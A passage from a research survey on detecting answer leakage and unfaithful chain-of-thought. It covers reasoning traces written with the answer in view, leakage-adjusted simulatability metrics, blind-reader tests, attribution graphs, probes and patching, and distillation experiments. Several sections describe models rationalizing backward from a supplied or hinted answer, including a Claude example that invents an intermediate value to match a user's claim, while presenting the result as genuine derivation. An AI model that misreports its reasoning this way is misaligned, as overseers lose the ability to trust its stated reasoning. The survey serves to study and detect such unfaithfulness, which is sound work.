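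Tang and colleagues provide evidence that the two distributions differ. They trained a translator model on pairs of traces for the same problem, one answer-conditioned and one that had passed the filter, and had it rewrite answer-conditioned traces to resemble the filtered ones. On a sample of 12,000 problems, the rewritten traces were closer to the filtered ones than the suppressed or skeleton traces at every level of difficulty. This held for two measures of distance between collections of text and one of similarity between paired traces. The rewritten traces also had the highest median predictability when the teacher model was given only the question. If prompted traces already followed the filtered distribution, the translator would have had little to correct. However, some of the improvement may be stylistic, since wording as well as reasoning affects all these measures.

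In *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b write solutions to competition problems without help, then scored those solutions with a helpful explanation in the prompt. The explanation lowered the average log-probability of both correct and incorrect solutions. Under ideal conditioning on the answer alone, a correct solution cannot become less likely. But an explanation contains more than the answer, so a correct solution that takes a different route can reasonably lose probability. According to the paper, the Bayesian interpretation of these changes holds only if the probabilities with and without the extra text come from one coherent joint distribution, which free-form prompts do not guarantee.

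An increase in log-probability beyond what ideal conditioning allows seems a better target for a test than dependence itself. Ideal conditioning can raise a correct trace's log-probability by at most $\log_2(1/Z)$, where $Z$ is the model's success rate on the problem. For a success rate of 1/16, the limit is 4 bits. If putting the answer in the prompt makes a correct trace 40 bits more probable, ordinary correct reasoning does not account for the other 36 bits. They could come from leakage, but also from format, since a difference of 0.01 bits per token caused by the prompt's wording adds up to 50 bits over 5,000 tokens. Zhou and colleagues found such probability ratios so noisy over long traces that they used a per-token average instead.

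### What an answer-blind baseline has to match

In practice, traces written without the answer also score above zero. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026), three Qwen3 models wrote solutions from the question alone. Qiu and Agarwal then measured how far a copy of each model diverged from the original's next-token predictions, with and without a worked solution in the copy's prompt. Adding the solution increased the divergence in all 12 combinations of model size and reasoning mode, by between 0.031 and 0.138. The models wrote these traces without seeing the solution, so the measure can rise by this much without any leakage.

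The shifts can also track correctness, though not in every setting. Nguyen and colleagues scored answer-blind traces on biology questions, putting the correct answer in the prompt during scoring. They measured how well the score separated correct from incorrect traces using the area under the curve, the chance that a randomly chosen correct trace outscores a randomly chosen incorrect one. It ranged from 0.813 to 0.924, so a detector that treated high scores as leakage would have flagged mostly correct traces. On AIME 2025, where they compared a helpful explanation with a misleading one, the area was 0.505, no better than chance.

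As with the answer-first rate, the baseline has to come from the same generator and problems, but it also needs the same scorer and a prompt that differs only in the answer. Where the answers can be checked, the baseline should include only correct traces, since a correct trace raises the answer's probability however it was written. Peng and colleagues' baseline meets only some of these conditions. Their blind traces came from the question alone, while the neutral prompt included instructions to write a structured solution and explanation. A blind trace may also lead to a good reply that differs from Qwen3-Max's reference reply, in which case it would do little to predict that reference. The gap between 0.26% and 5.8% of surprisal removed thus combines the effect of seeing a reply with the effect of writing toward that particular reply.

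The result also depends on how the starting probability $P(A \mid Q)$ is defined. Zhou and colleagues distinguish a model's probability of answering correctly at once from its probability after reasoning, averaged over all the traces it might write. Bayes' rule requires the second, but probabilistic anchoring uses the first because it takes much less compute. Suppose a model gives the answer 18 a probability of 10% when it answers immediately and 90% on average after reasoning. A trace that raises the probability to 95% removes 98% of the surprisal measured from the first probability, but only 51% measured from the second. Starting from the immediate answer therefore makes much of an ordinary trace's usefulness look like anchoring.

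Peng and colleagues' work shows how much a baseline can change a conclusion. An earlier version of the paper used a different middle measure, based on how evenly entropy was spread over a trace's steps. It rose from 55.9 under the neutral prompt to 57.4 under suppression and 58.4 with the threat, which seemed to support the ironic process. When they recalibrated it against answer-blind traces, the scores became 10.88, 10.65 and 11.53, and the rise under ordinary suppression disappeared. The old measure also tended to increase with trace length. They replaced it with trajectory anchoring, which at least compares the model's predictions with and without the answer.

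## Tests with a reader who has not seen the answer

The scores in the previous section cannot distinguish a good derivation from a rationalisation, because both make the answer more probable. Another approach is to give the question and the trace to a reader, either a person or a second model, who has not seen the reference answer, and check whether the trace helps that reader reach it. This tests whether the trace is self-contained, regardless of how it was produced.

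The obvious way to score a trace is by how often readers who have it answer correctly. But no trace for the pencil problem can score higher than "The answer is 18". Researchers encountered this difficulty before models wrote long traces, when they were evaluating rationales (short written explanations of an answer). The tests now run on reasoning traces come from their three main corrections.

### Scoring leaking explanations separately

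In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) started from simulatability, the degree to which an observer can predict a model's output. As their observer, or simulator, they trained a small language model, T5-Base, to predict another model's answers from the question, the explanation or both. The datasets were a version of CommonsenseQA with three options per question and SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another. On SNLI, the simulator was right 98.36% of the time with human explanations and 99.97% with explanations that a model wrote to fit its own answer.

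The researchers made two corrections. They subtracted the simulator's success from the question alone, and they scored leaking and non-leaking explanations separately. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator can predict the answer from it without the question. Let $c_i(\cdot)$ be 1 if the simulator predicts answer $i$ from the material in brackets and 0 otherwise, and let $n_k$ be the number of explanations with $c_i(R) = k$. The leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) score is

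$$\mathrm{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,c_i(R)=k}\bigl[c_i(Q,R) - c_i(Q)\bigr], \qquad \mathrm{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\mathrm{LAS}_0 + \mathrm{LAS}_1\bigr).$$

Each explanation contributes 1, 0 or −1. For one question in the data, about when people buy more products, the correct answer is "economic boom", but a human annotator's explanation was "being able to use", which is one of the wrong options. The simulator answered correctly from the question alone and incorrectly with the explanation, so this explanation contributes −1 to the non-leaking group.

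Suppose a set of 100 explanations gives these results:

| Group | Explanations | Right from the question | Right with the explanation | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 50 | 78 | 28/80 = 0.35 |
| Not leaking | 20 | 12 | 9 | −3/20 = −0.15 |

The plain gain is 25 extra correct predictions in 100, or 0.25. LAS is lower, at (0.35 − 0.15)/2 = 0.10, because the explanations that did not give the answer away misled the simulator more often than they helped.

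The next table gives the measured scores in percentage points. Hase and colleagues tried two designs, one with separate models for explaining and answering and one with a single model for both.

| Who wrote the explanation | SNLI | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 14.7 |
| Separate models, answer given to the explainer | 6.7 | 10.3 |
| Separate models, question only | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| Single model, answer given | 4.3 | −1.3 |
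| Single model, question only | −15.8 | −7.1 |

In both designs, explanations written for a given answer scored higher than those written from the question alone. The given answer was the model's own choice or one of the options, not taken from an answer key. A high LAS score is therefore no evidence that an explanation was written without knowing the answer. It shows that the explanation helps a reader, and one written backwards from the answer may help very well.

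The score also depends heavily on the simulator. When the researchers replaced T5-Base with RoBERTa-Large, the score for human explanations on SNLI fell from 4.3 to −1.1. The division into leaking and non-leaking explanations is also unreliable. Three of the researchers took the simulator's role on 600 items and could infer the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that T5-Base had classed as non-leaking, or about two-fifths. Each group supplies half the score, and T5-Base classes about 97% of human explanations on SNLI as leaking, so each non-leaking explanation there counts about 32 times as much as a leaking one.

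Asking people to rate the explanations did not avoid the leakage problem. Crowdworkers' ratings were predicted better by whether an explanation gave away the answer than by whether it helped the simulator.

LAS is of little use for complete reasoning traces, since almost all of them state their answer. Both pencil solutions would be in the leaking group and have the same gain. If every trace leaks, $n_0$ is zero and the score is undefined.

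### Crediting what a restatement lacks

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare each rationale with a bare restatement of the answer. They turn the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator" into the sentence "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One evaluator model, $g'$, learns to predict the answer from this sentence, $B$. Another, $g$, learns to predict it from the sentence and the rationale together. The score is

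$$\mathrm{REV} = \log g(A \mid R, B) - \log g'(A \mid B).$$

If the rationale raises the answer's probability from 0.4 to 0.8, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. A rationale that only repeats the restatement $B$ should score about zero, and one that supports a different answer scores below zero. The score resembles probabilistic anchoring, with $B$ as the starting point. $B$ contains the answer, but the evaluators see neither the original question nor the options, so they still have to work out which words are the answer.

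On ECQA, a collection of explanations for commonsense questions, human rationales averaged 0.79 and rationales a model wrote from the correct answer averaged 0.78. Those a model wrote before choosing its own answer averaged 0.56. Crowdworkers ranked the sources in the same order, whereas LAS rated the restatements quite highly. On all four datasets, rationales written from the correct answer scored higher than those from models that had not seen it, as they had under LAS.

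REV credits a rationale for supporting an answer, whether or not the answer is correct. Rationales from GPT-3 averaged 0.92 and those from Google's LaMDA 0.99, although GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA 59%. The measure also fails when every question has the same few possible answers. For a true-or-false question, a statement like "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" already gives the answer, so a good rationale has nothing to add. Chen and colleagues attribute the very low REV scores on SNLI explanations, 0.08 even for those written by humans, to formulaic wording, but this problem probably contributes too.

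### Training an evaluator to ignore the leak

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, try to remove the value of the leaking words themselves. Their method has three steps:

1. A very simple model learns to predict the answer from rationales alone. Because it is too weak to follow an argument, it relies on giveaway words, and the researchers identify these by measuring how much each word contributes to its predictions across the dataset.
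2. A second model rewrites the giveaway words once for each possible answer. "The answer is True" then appears in one version and "The answer is False" in another, both labelled with the correct answer.
3. An evaluator trains on all the versions. An added penalty grows when rescaling its predictions would improve the fit to one set of versions, which pushes it towards words that are equally informative in every set.

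The score is the average of $\log p_\Phi(A \mid Q, R) - \log p_\Theta(A \mid Q)$, where $\Phi$ is this evaluator and $\Theta$ is a baseline that sees only the question. The researchers added deliberate leaks to StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions with lists of relevant facts, and tested the score on the result.

| Rationale | LAS | REV | Evaluator without the three steps | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
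| Human-written facts | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.121 | 0.115 |
| The same facts plus the stated answer | Undefined | 0.145 | 0.673 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer restated as a sentence | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.505 | 0.043 |
| The stated answer alone | Undefined | 0.147 | 0.673 | 0.038 |

Without the three steps, a rationale that states the answer scores 0.673, close to the 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) that a reader gains by going from a coin flip to certainty. With them, adding the answer to the facts hardly changes the score, and stating the answer alone scores a third as much as the facts. RORA was the only one of these measures to score both sets of facts above both empty rationales. Its scores for individual model-written rationales correlated at 0.36 with human judgements, compared with 0.05 for REV. Because 0.36 is still a modest correlation, RORA is better suited to comparing collections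 of rationales than to judging a single one.

Blanking out the words that give away the answer works less well, because a reader can infer the missing words from what remains. In English, if a main verb's form doesn't match the rest of the sentence, a blank before it is probably a negation. Jiang and colleagues found that models learned to exploit such clues.

RORA would be hard to apply to mathematics. The simple model can learn that words such as "True" give the answer away because they recur across a dataset, but a number such as 18 may be the answer to one problem and not to the next. The rewriting step also needs a list of possible answers, and AIME problems have a thousand possible answers.

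### Passing partial traces between models

With long traces, researchers can show the reader only the part before the answer appears. Cheng and colleagues had three "provider" models write traces for AIME, MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions with ten options) and ZebraLogic (logic-grid puzzles). They divided each trace into ten segments of similar length and gave four weaker "receiver" models the question with the first segment, then the first two, and so on. Each time, the receiver either had to answer at once, as in the forced-answer probes on a single model, or could reason further first. They sampled five responses and took the majority answer.

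Receivers given complete traces came within half a percentage point of the providers' accuracy on AIME and MMLU-Pro, and within four points on ZebraLogic. To measure how much of this came from copying, the researchers marked the first segment containing the full answer and checked whether each receiver first answered correctly before that segment.

| Problems | First success before the full answer, answering at once | First success before the full answer, reasoning further |
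|---|---|---|
| AIME | 5.5% | 88.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.4% | Not reported |
| ZebraLogic | 40.1% | 77.1% |

These shares cover only cases where the provider was right and the receiver succeeded at some point. On AIME, a receiver that had to answer immediately almost always needed to see the answer, but one that could continue reasoning usually succeeded from an unfinished trace. On such problems, a test that gives readers whole traces and makes them answer immediately would therefore mostly measure copying.

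Some of the early successes do not come from the trace, since the receivers could solve 16% to 46% of the AIME problems unaided and each trace gave them many chances to succeed. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked separately at 494 partial traces that did not yet contain the answer but enabled a receiver to solve an AIME problem it had failed alone. A language model judged that 235 of these mainly supplied an approach and 234 mainly supplied intermediate results. The researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 labels they checked. The 494 cases are much better evidence than the 88.1% figure that partial reasoning helps.

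In the logic grids, a single marker for the full answer can mislead because much of the answer may appear before it. Receivers that had to answer at once had seen an average of 82.8% of the grid's entries when they first succeeded, so many successes "before the answer" required little more than filling in the last few entries. Receivers that could reason further had seen only 37.7%.

All these comparisons depend on marking the right segment. On MMLU-Pro and ZebraLogic, a DeepSeek model was instructed to find the complete answer in one continuous statement, without solving the problem or combining separate hints. The researchers checked 50 of its decisions on each dataset and agreed with all 100, which is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6% on each dataset. They did not check the AIME traces, where a string search marked the answer. A chance match would place the answer too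 early and so understate the share of successes that came before it.

The providers in this experiment worked answer-blind, so the results describe how ordinary traces help other models. To test for answer leakage, a researcher would run the same procedure on answer-conditioned and answer-blind traces from one provider. If receivers that answer at once succeed earlier in the answer-conditioned traces, those traces reveal the answer sooner. If receivers that reason further succeed less often when given only the part of those traces before the answer appears, the steps are probably less useful.

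### Readers that are too strong or too weak

A strong reader may not need the trace. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the labels that a text classifier would assign, with and without explanations of the classifier. They balanced the test items so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, which means a reader that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. With only the task description and the label names, one reader scored above 0.7 on several datasets, and explanations generally added little. For a group of medical biographies, one explanation associated dentists with teeth and dentistry, while another listed professors and scholarship as evidence against the label. Both led to the same score, 0.712.

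As with forced-answer probes, the basic control is to have the reader answer without the trace. Researchers can then focus on the problems it gets wrong. Poché and colleagues also recommend using several different readers and including a control explanation that deliberately reveals the label and nothing else. When they replaced the label names with codes such as "Class_0" to stop readers from guessing, an explanation that only matched each code to its name outperformed every real explanation.

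*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) uses a stricter control by hiding the problem from the reader and showing only the trace, cut off before its answer. The reader then finds it much harder to solve the problem independently, unless the trace restates the question. The control also penalises sound traces that rely on facts in the question without repeating them.

A strong reader can also fill gaps in a trace. If a trace for the pencil problem omits the line that gives 168, a capable model will multiply 7 by 24 itself, and its success will hide the omission. Weaker readers expose such gaps but may fail on sound reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues had two small models, with about one and four billion parameters, continue partial traces from twelve larger ones. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the twelve, but its traces ranked eleventh for helping the small readers. Wrong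 answers cannot explain this ranking, because the test used only problems that all twelve had solved. A likelier cause is that GPT-OSS-120B leaves out steps the small models need.

Changing the reader made little difference to such rankings. The two small readers' rankings correlated at 0.90, and those from a seven-billion-parameter reader largely agreed with both. The researchers also recalculated the scores using only the part of each trace before the correct answer appeared. The new rankings correlated with the originals at 0.84 on average, so early disclosure explains little of the difference between models.

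When small models judged whether mathematical traces were correct, they were more accurate on traces from models that ranked high for helpfulness. This relationship disappeared on graduate-level science questions once the researchers controlled for length, probably because the small models lacked the facts they needed to check the claims. A weak reader's failure is therefore informative only in a subject where that reader can follow answer-blind traces of similar difficulty.

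Readers can also follow a trace to a wrong answer. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026) gave five models the same traces for medical calculations, after another model had removed explicit statements of the answer. Agreement between the models rose from 25% with no trace to as much as 66%, and some of the new agreement was on wrong answers. Average accuracy was 29% with no trace and between 23% and 39% with a trace from one of the five. Agreement shows that a trace is persuasive but not that it is correct, so researchers also have to score the readers against the reference answer.

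### When removing the answer removes a step

Deleting the stated answer from a trace, as Pal and colleagues did, keeps the reader from simply copying it but can also remove reasoning the reader needs. Suppose a trace reaches $x^2 = 16$ for a length $x$ and ends, "A length cannot be negative, so $x = 4$." Deleting that sentence also removes the reason for rejecting −4, so a reader may answer −4 even though the original trace was sound.

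Deleting the answer from a trace can also leave a leak in place. If we delete every 18 from the circular pencil solution, the text still includes the 168 pencils in the boxes and the 150 that the pupils took. A reader can subtract to get 18, even though the trace used the answer to get 168. Cutting the trace just before the first 18 works better here. The reader then sees only the 150 in the circular solution, but both numbers in the derived one.

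A cut also removes any legitimate steps after it, so the reader should be allowed to continue reasoning. Making the same cut or deletion in answer-blind traces of the same problem shows how much of the loss comes from the editing itself.

Another solution is to leave the answer in and have the reader predict how the model will answer related questions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), the reader makes these predictions after seeing the original question and the model's answer, both with and without the explanation. An explanation that only restates the original answer doesn't help, because the reader already has it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar test with people as well as models.

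Both papers test predictions of a model's behaviour, but the design could be adapted to test whether a reader can learn a method from a trace. If the school bought eight boxes instead of seven, a reader could update the derived solution: 8 × 24 = 192, and 192 − 150 = 42. The circular solution never uses the number of boxes, so a reader could not use it to find the new answer. The test would need a reader that cannot solve the new problem without the trace, and such a reader may be difficult to find for a problem this simple.

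## Evidence from inside the model

A blind reader can show that a trace is self-contained, but not how the model arrived at each step. A model could write "Seven boxes of 24 hold 168 pencils" after multiplying 7 by 24 or after working back from the 18 in the answer key. These two processes differ in the model's activations, the numbers that each layer calculates for every token. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends checking written reasoning with experiments on the model's internals.

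### An intermediate value worked out backwards

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a case of this kind in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The problem involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but the model cannot calculate that cosine directly. The user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model's chain of thought gave the cosine as 0.8, the value that makes the product 4. The true value, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755, so a reader with a calculator might take 0.8 for ordinary rounding.

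The researchers traced the 0.8 with an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal components contributed to a given token. They built it in four steps:

1. They trained a replacement for the model's neurons, because a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. The replacement has 30 million "features", few of which are active at once. Many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or the number 5.
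2. They ran the prompt through this replacement model. Wherever its output differed from the original's, they added the difference back as an "error node", which has no interpretation. They copied the attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, from the original model.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next token. A contribution is the feature's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target.
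4. They removed the features that contributed little and grouped the rest by meaning, by hand.

In the resulting graph, features for the suggested answer, 4, and for the upcoming multiplication by 5 fed into features for 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, which promoted the digit 8. The model had worked backward from the suggested answer, using the next step to find the value that the current step had to produce.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by intervening in the original model. In a simpler example, Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph contains an intermediate Texas step. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". In the cosine problem, suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved the response away from 0.8.

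They also changed the suggested answer, and the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new one. When the problem required the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested. This is a wrong-key experiment like those described earlier. The graph also shows where the leak occurs, at an intermediate value that comparing final answers would not identify.

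This is strong evidence that a model can work backwards from a supplied answer, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successes. They also had a clear guess about this prompt before they analysed it. Their method doesn't explain attention patterns, so it cannot show why the model took up the user's answer. A graph with no sign of calculation is even weaker evidence that none took place, because the calculation could be in the parts that the method misses.

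### Replacing the activations of a trace

Activation patching is an intervention that takes fewer resources and doesn't require anyone to interpret features. The researcher runs a model on two prompts, copies activations from one run into the other, and measures the change in the output. *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) used it to test whether an answer depends on the trace before it. One prompt contained a question, a trace and a final answer, and the other left out the trace. The researchers replaced the first run's activations at the trace's tokens with matched ones from the second run. As a control, they patched the same number of randomly chosen tokens outside the trace.

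Let $\Delta_{\text{cot}}$ be the resulting fall in the log-probability of the answer when they patched the trace, and $\Delta_{\text{ctrl}}$ the fall when they patched the control tokens, with any rise counted as 0. Their score, CoT-mediated influence, is

$$\mathrm{CMI} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{cot}} - \Delta_{\text{ctrl}})}{\Delta_{\text{cot}} + \Delta_{\text{ctrl}}}.$$

If patching the trace lowers the answer's log-probability by 3 units and patching the control lowers it by 1, the score is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. If both lower it by 3, the score is 0, even though patching the trace had an effect. A score near zero can therefore mean that the answer doesn't depend on the trace or that any patch disrupts the model's output.

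The main test used eight handwritten items on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model. Both factual questions scored 0, the three arithmetic items scored between 0 and 0.125, and the three logic items scored 0, 0.367 and 0.564. The paper's text gives the highest score as 0.375, which conflicts with its table. These scores are averages over layers, and four items reached 1.0 in some group of layers, so a low average can hide a strong dependence in particular layers.

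In this test, the reported "near-total bypass" on factual questions is based on two versions of one question, which country Paris is the capital of. A model hardly needs a trace to answer it. The highest score came from a wrong trace, "Bob is between Alice and Carol, so Bob must be the oldest", followed by the answer Bob, so a trace's influence on the answer doesn't show that its reasoning is sound.

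Two problems weaken the result further. With the trace intact, the log-probability of "France" was −12.3, a probability of about five in a million if the logarithms are natural, which is implausibly low for such an easy question. The published prompts also already end with the final answer, so the calculation may have measured how likely the model was to write it a second time.

The researchers also wrote the traces themselves, so the experiment tests how a model reads a trace, which can differ from how it writes one. Garcia stopped two small models after the first step of their own solutions to grade-school problems. The models could already give the answer in fewer than 5% of the trials that ended correctly. Small models often copy the answer stated in a finished trace, so patching a finished trace can miss the step-by-step work that produced it.

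### Comparing circuits with the written steps

A circuit is the set of model components that carries out a particular computation. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) used attribution graphs to build an automatic detector called CIE-Scorer. Tracing every token in a long chain of thought takes too much memory, so the detector selects a few tokens in each sentence. It favours tokens the model was uncertain about and tokens whose replacement would change the sentence's meaning or the model's later predictions.

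For each sentence, the detector builds a small attribution graph around the selected tokens, and a neural network compresses that graph into a list of numbers representing the sentence's internal computation. A second list, the average of the model's activations over the sentence, represents the written step. The detector then links the sentences into two networks, one for each kind of list, and finds the best match between them. The final score combines differences in content and in how the sentences connect. A large score counts as evidence that the trace is unfaithful.

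The researchers tested it on traces that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

| Detector | What it examines | Logic | Common misconceptions | Algebra | Biomedicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Answers from shortened traces | 48.6 | 52.6 | 53.3 | 48.3 |
| Adding mistakes | Answers after an error enters the trace | 47.9 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 51.6 |
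| Answer tracing | The answer's probability during the trace | 45.9 | 50.5 | 30.8 | 76.2 |
| LLM judge | The text, graded by a rubric | 59.4 | 67.3 | 70.3 | 69.2 |
| CRV, an earlier circuit detector | Summary statistics of full circuits | Out of memory | 66.7 | 62.8 | Out of memory |
| CIE-Scorer | Circuits compared with written steps | 60.8 | 71.5 | 72.8 | 79.7 |

CIE-Scorer beat the best alternative on all four datasets, but only by 1.4 to 4.2 points, and it still misclassified 22% to 31% of traces. The LLM judge, which needs no access to activations, scored nearly as well on three of the four.

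The method is also less independent than its name suggests. Both representations come from inside the model, and the researchers used human labels to train the detector, pulling the two representations together for traces labelled faithful and pushing them apart for the others. A large score therefore means that a trace resembles those people labelled unfaithful, not that the detector has directly measured a gap between thought and text. Detectors trained on other subjects also transferred poorly to algebra, mostly achieving less than half the F1 score of a detector trained on algebra. This matters here because much answer-conditioned training data is mathematical.

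### Predicting the answer before the reasoning

Cox and colleagues built probes that could often predict a model's final answer before its reasoning began. They averaged the activations that preceded "yes" answers and subtracted the average for "no" answers, which gave them a direction in activation space. The probes predict the answer to a new question by whether its activations fall towards the "yes" or "no" end of that direction.

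They then added this direction to the activations while the model wrote (steering). Steering often reversed correct answers, and did so more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions. When pushed towards "yes" on a sports question, one model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to support the wrong answer. Of 200 steered traces that a language model classified, 47 contained an invented premise that supported the conclusion, 40 had true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow, and 108 had both faults. Because the steering continued through the final answer, some of the effect may come from pushing the answer token directly.

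The effect was much weaker in GPT-OSS-20B, a model trained to reason at length. The probe predicted the model's answers well on only one of the four tasks, and steering changed almost none of the answers. Larger reasoning models settle on some answers early. Boppana and colleagues trained probes that combine activations from many tokens, and applied them to DeepSeek-R1. In 215 of 522 traces on mostly factual questions, the probe started with at least 90% confidence in one answer and never dropped below that. They also compared how fast accuracy rose during a trace for the probe and for a language model reading the text. The average difference in slope was 0.417 on these questions and 0.012 on graduate-level science, where the answer emerged in the activations and the text at about the same rate.

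A successful probe doesn't always show that a model has decided on an answer. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers. They probed its activations just before it first named a wrong candidate and before it had named the right one. The probes identified the candidate it was about to name 96.6% of the time, but its final answer only 22.1% of the time (chance was 18.6%).

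In an exploratory test, researchers replaced the activations before one candidate's name with those from before another's. The next name the model wrote changed to the other candidate's in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%. So a probe that detects 18 just before a model writes "18" may have detected only the next word.

This doesn't account for every early prediction. On multiple-choice questions, Han and colleagues found that the final answer was much easier to read from Qwen3-8B than the next option, even before the model had mentioned any option. This is the reverse of the first experiment's result, but the task, the probe and the positions all differed too, so the cause of the reversal is unknown.

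### Early decisions and supplied answers

None of these probing experiments included an answer in the prompt, so they show early decisions rather than leakage. If the prompt contains 18, a probe that finds 18 before the reasoning may only be detecting the copy in the prompt.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) came closer to testing for leakage. They asked three models, each with four to eight billion parameters, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an expert's opinion or a tag marking the correct choice. They called a response "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, and "aligned" if it chose that option both with and without the hint. They removed traces that openly mentioned an expert's hint or a tag, then trained probes to distinguish motivated responses from aligned ones.

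Probes applied before the reasoning detected motivated reasoning about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small language model that read the prompt and the whole trace. Probes applied at the end did better than GPT-5-nano, clearly for two of the three models and slightly for the third. On one question, Qwen3-8B switched from A to B after a tag marked B as correct, and wrote a justification that GPT-5-nano accepted, but the probe scored the response 0.954 for motivated reasoning. Probes applied before the reasoning separated motivated responses from all others, including those where the model would resist the hint, with an area under the curve between 0.65 and 0.82, where 0.5 is chance.

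The researchers used a separate probe to predict which option the hint had named. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, its accuracy was 99% at the start of the trace, close to chance (25%) in the middle, and 95% at the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it prepares its answer. But the probe could also recover the hinted option from traces that ended in a different answer, so finding that option in the activations doesn't show that the model used it.

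The labels limit what can be concluded about training data from these results. Models usually answer such questions correctly, so the hint was probably correct for most aligned responses and wrong for most motivated ones. The probes may therefore partly detect whether the model considers the hinted option correct. A response also counts as aligned whenever the final answer stays the same, even if the hint changed every reasoning step. If a model can solve the pencil problem but writes the circular solution from the key, its response would count as aligned. Mirtaheri and Belkin note that models may process correct hints differently from misleading ones, and leave that question to future work.

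When the key is correct, it is more useful to test whether its representation feeds into a particular step, as the 4 fed into the 0.8. Researchers would have to trace that step and then suppress the key's features to see whether the step changes. Doing this for every number in a long trace would take a great deal of computation. The test also requires the model's weights, so a developer who only buys traces from a commercial model cannot run it.

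## What happens to models trained on answer-conditioned reasoning

A developer who cannot look inside a teacher model can still train a student on its traces and measure how well the student performs. This gives an outside check on the other tests, since an early answer or a high anchoring score could be a harmless stylistic habit. If a student does worse after training on answer-conditioned traces than on answer-blind traces for the same problems, the two kinds of trace differ in a way that affects what the student learns.

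### An experiment with one difference

Lee and colleagues ran the most tightly controlled version of this check, with Qwen3-8B as both teacher and student. For each problem, the model wrote two traces from the question alone and two from a prompt that also gave the answer and asked for reasoning that reaches it. They kept the first correct trace of each kind and dropped problems that didn't have both, leaving 935 matched pairs. They then trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the answer-blind traces and another on the answer-conditioned ones, using the same settings. Each copy trained on its traces once, in about twenty updates, with no reference answer in its prompts.

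The table gives each student's accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs. The researchers calculated the losses before rounding.

| Test | Answer-blind student | Answer-conditioned student | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Minerva (graduate-level science and engineering) | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
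| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |
| MMLU (multiple choice, general knowledge) | 54.8 | 54.0 | 0.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple choice, graduate science) | 37.6 | 40.2 | −2.6 |

The untrained model scored 95.2% on MATH-500, so training on answer-blind traces left the score unchanged and training on answer-conditioned traces lowered it. The drop was zero on the easiest of the five levels and about 20 points on the two hardest. In one run on the 500 problems, the answer-blind student solved 86 that the answer-conditioned student missed, and missed 8 that the answer-conditioned student solved.

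Lee and colleagues say scores did not fall on the multiple-choice tests because choosing an option requires little derivation. That explanation is doubtful for GPQA-Diamond, whose questions are difficult. The untrained model scored only 41.9% on that test, while Peng and colleagues measured 58.1% for Qwen3-8B. Lee and colleagues' set-up may therefore have produced too little reasoning for a drop to show.

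Trace length does not explain the results. Answer-conditioned traces are usually shorter, so the researchers cut each answer-blind trace to the length of its answer-conditioned counterpart, kept the correct answer, and trained another student. That student scored 95.0% on MATH-500.

On problems where both students gave an answer, the answer-conditioned student was 9.5 points less accurate. It also gave no usable answer within the 32,768-token limit on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the other student. Its responses were about 29% longer on average, although its training traces were shorter.

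The student also learned to answer early. It stated its final answer in the first 20% of its reasoning in 48.7% of its MATH-500 traces, against 36.5% for the answer-blind student. Part of that gap comes from the length of the traces. On problems that both students and the untrained model solved, the gap was 9.4 points by relative position but only 2.3 to 4.4 points when the researchers counted characters from the start. In 74.2% of its wrong traces, the student stated its wrong answer early, as if it wrote a guess where its training traces had the answer key and then reasoned towards that guess.

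### Which part of the traces did the damage

The answer-conditioned prompt contains the answer and an instruction to produce reasoning that reaches it. To separate their effects, the researchers kept the answer and changed the instruction.

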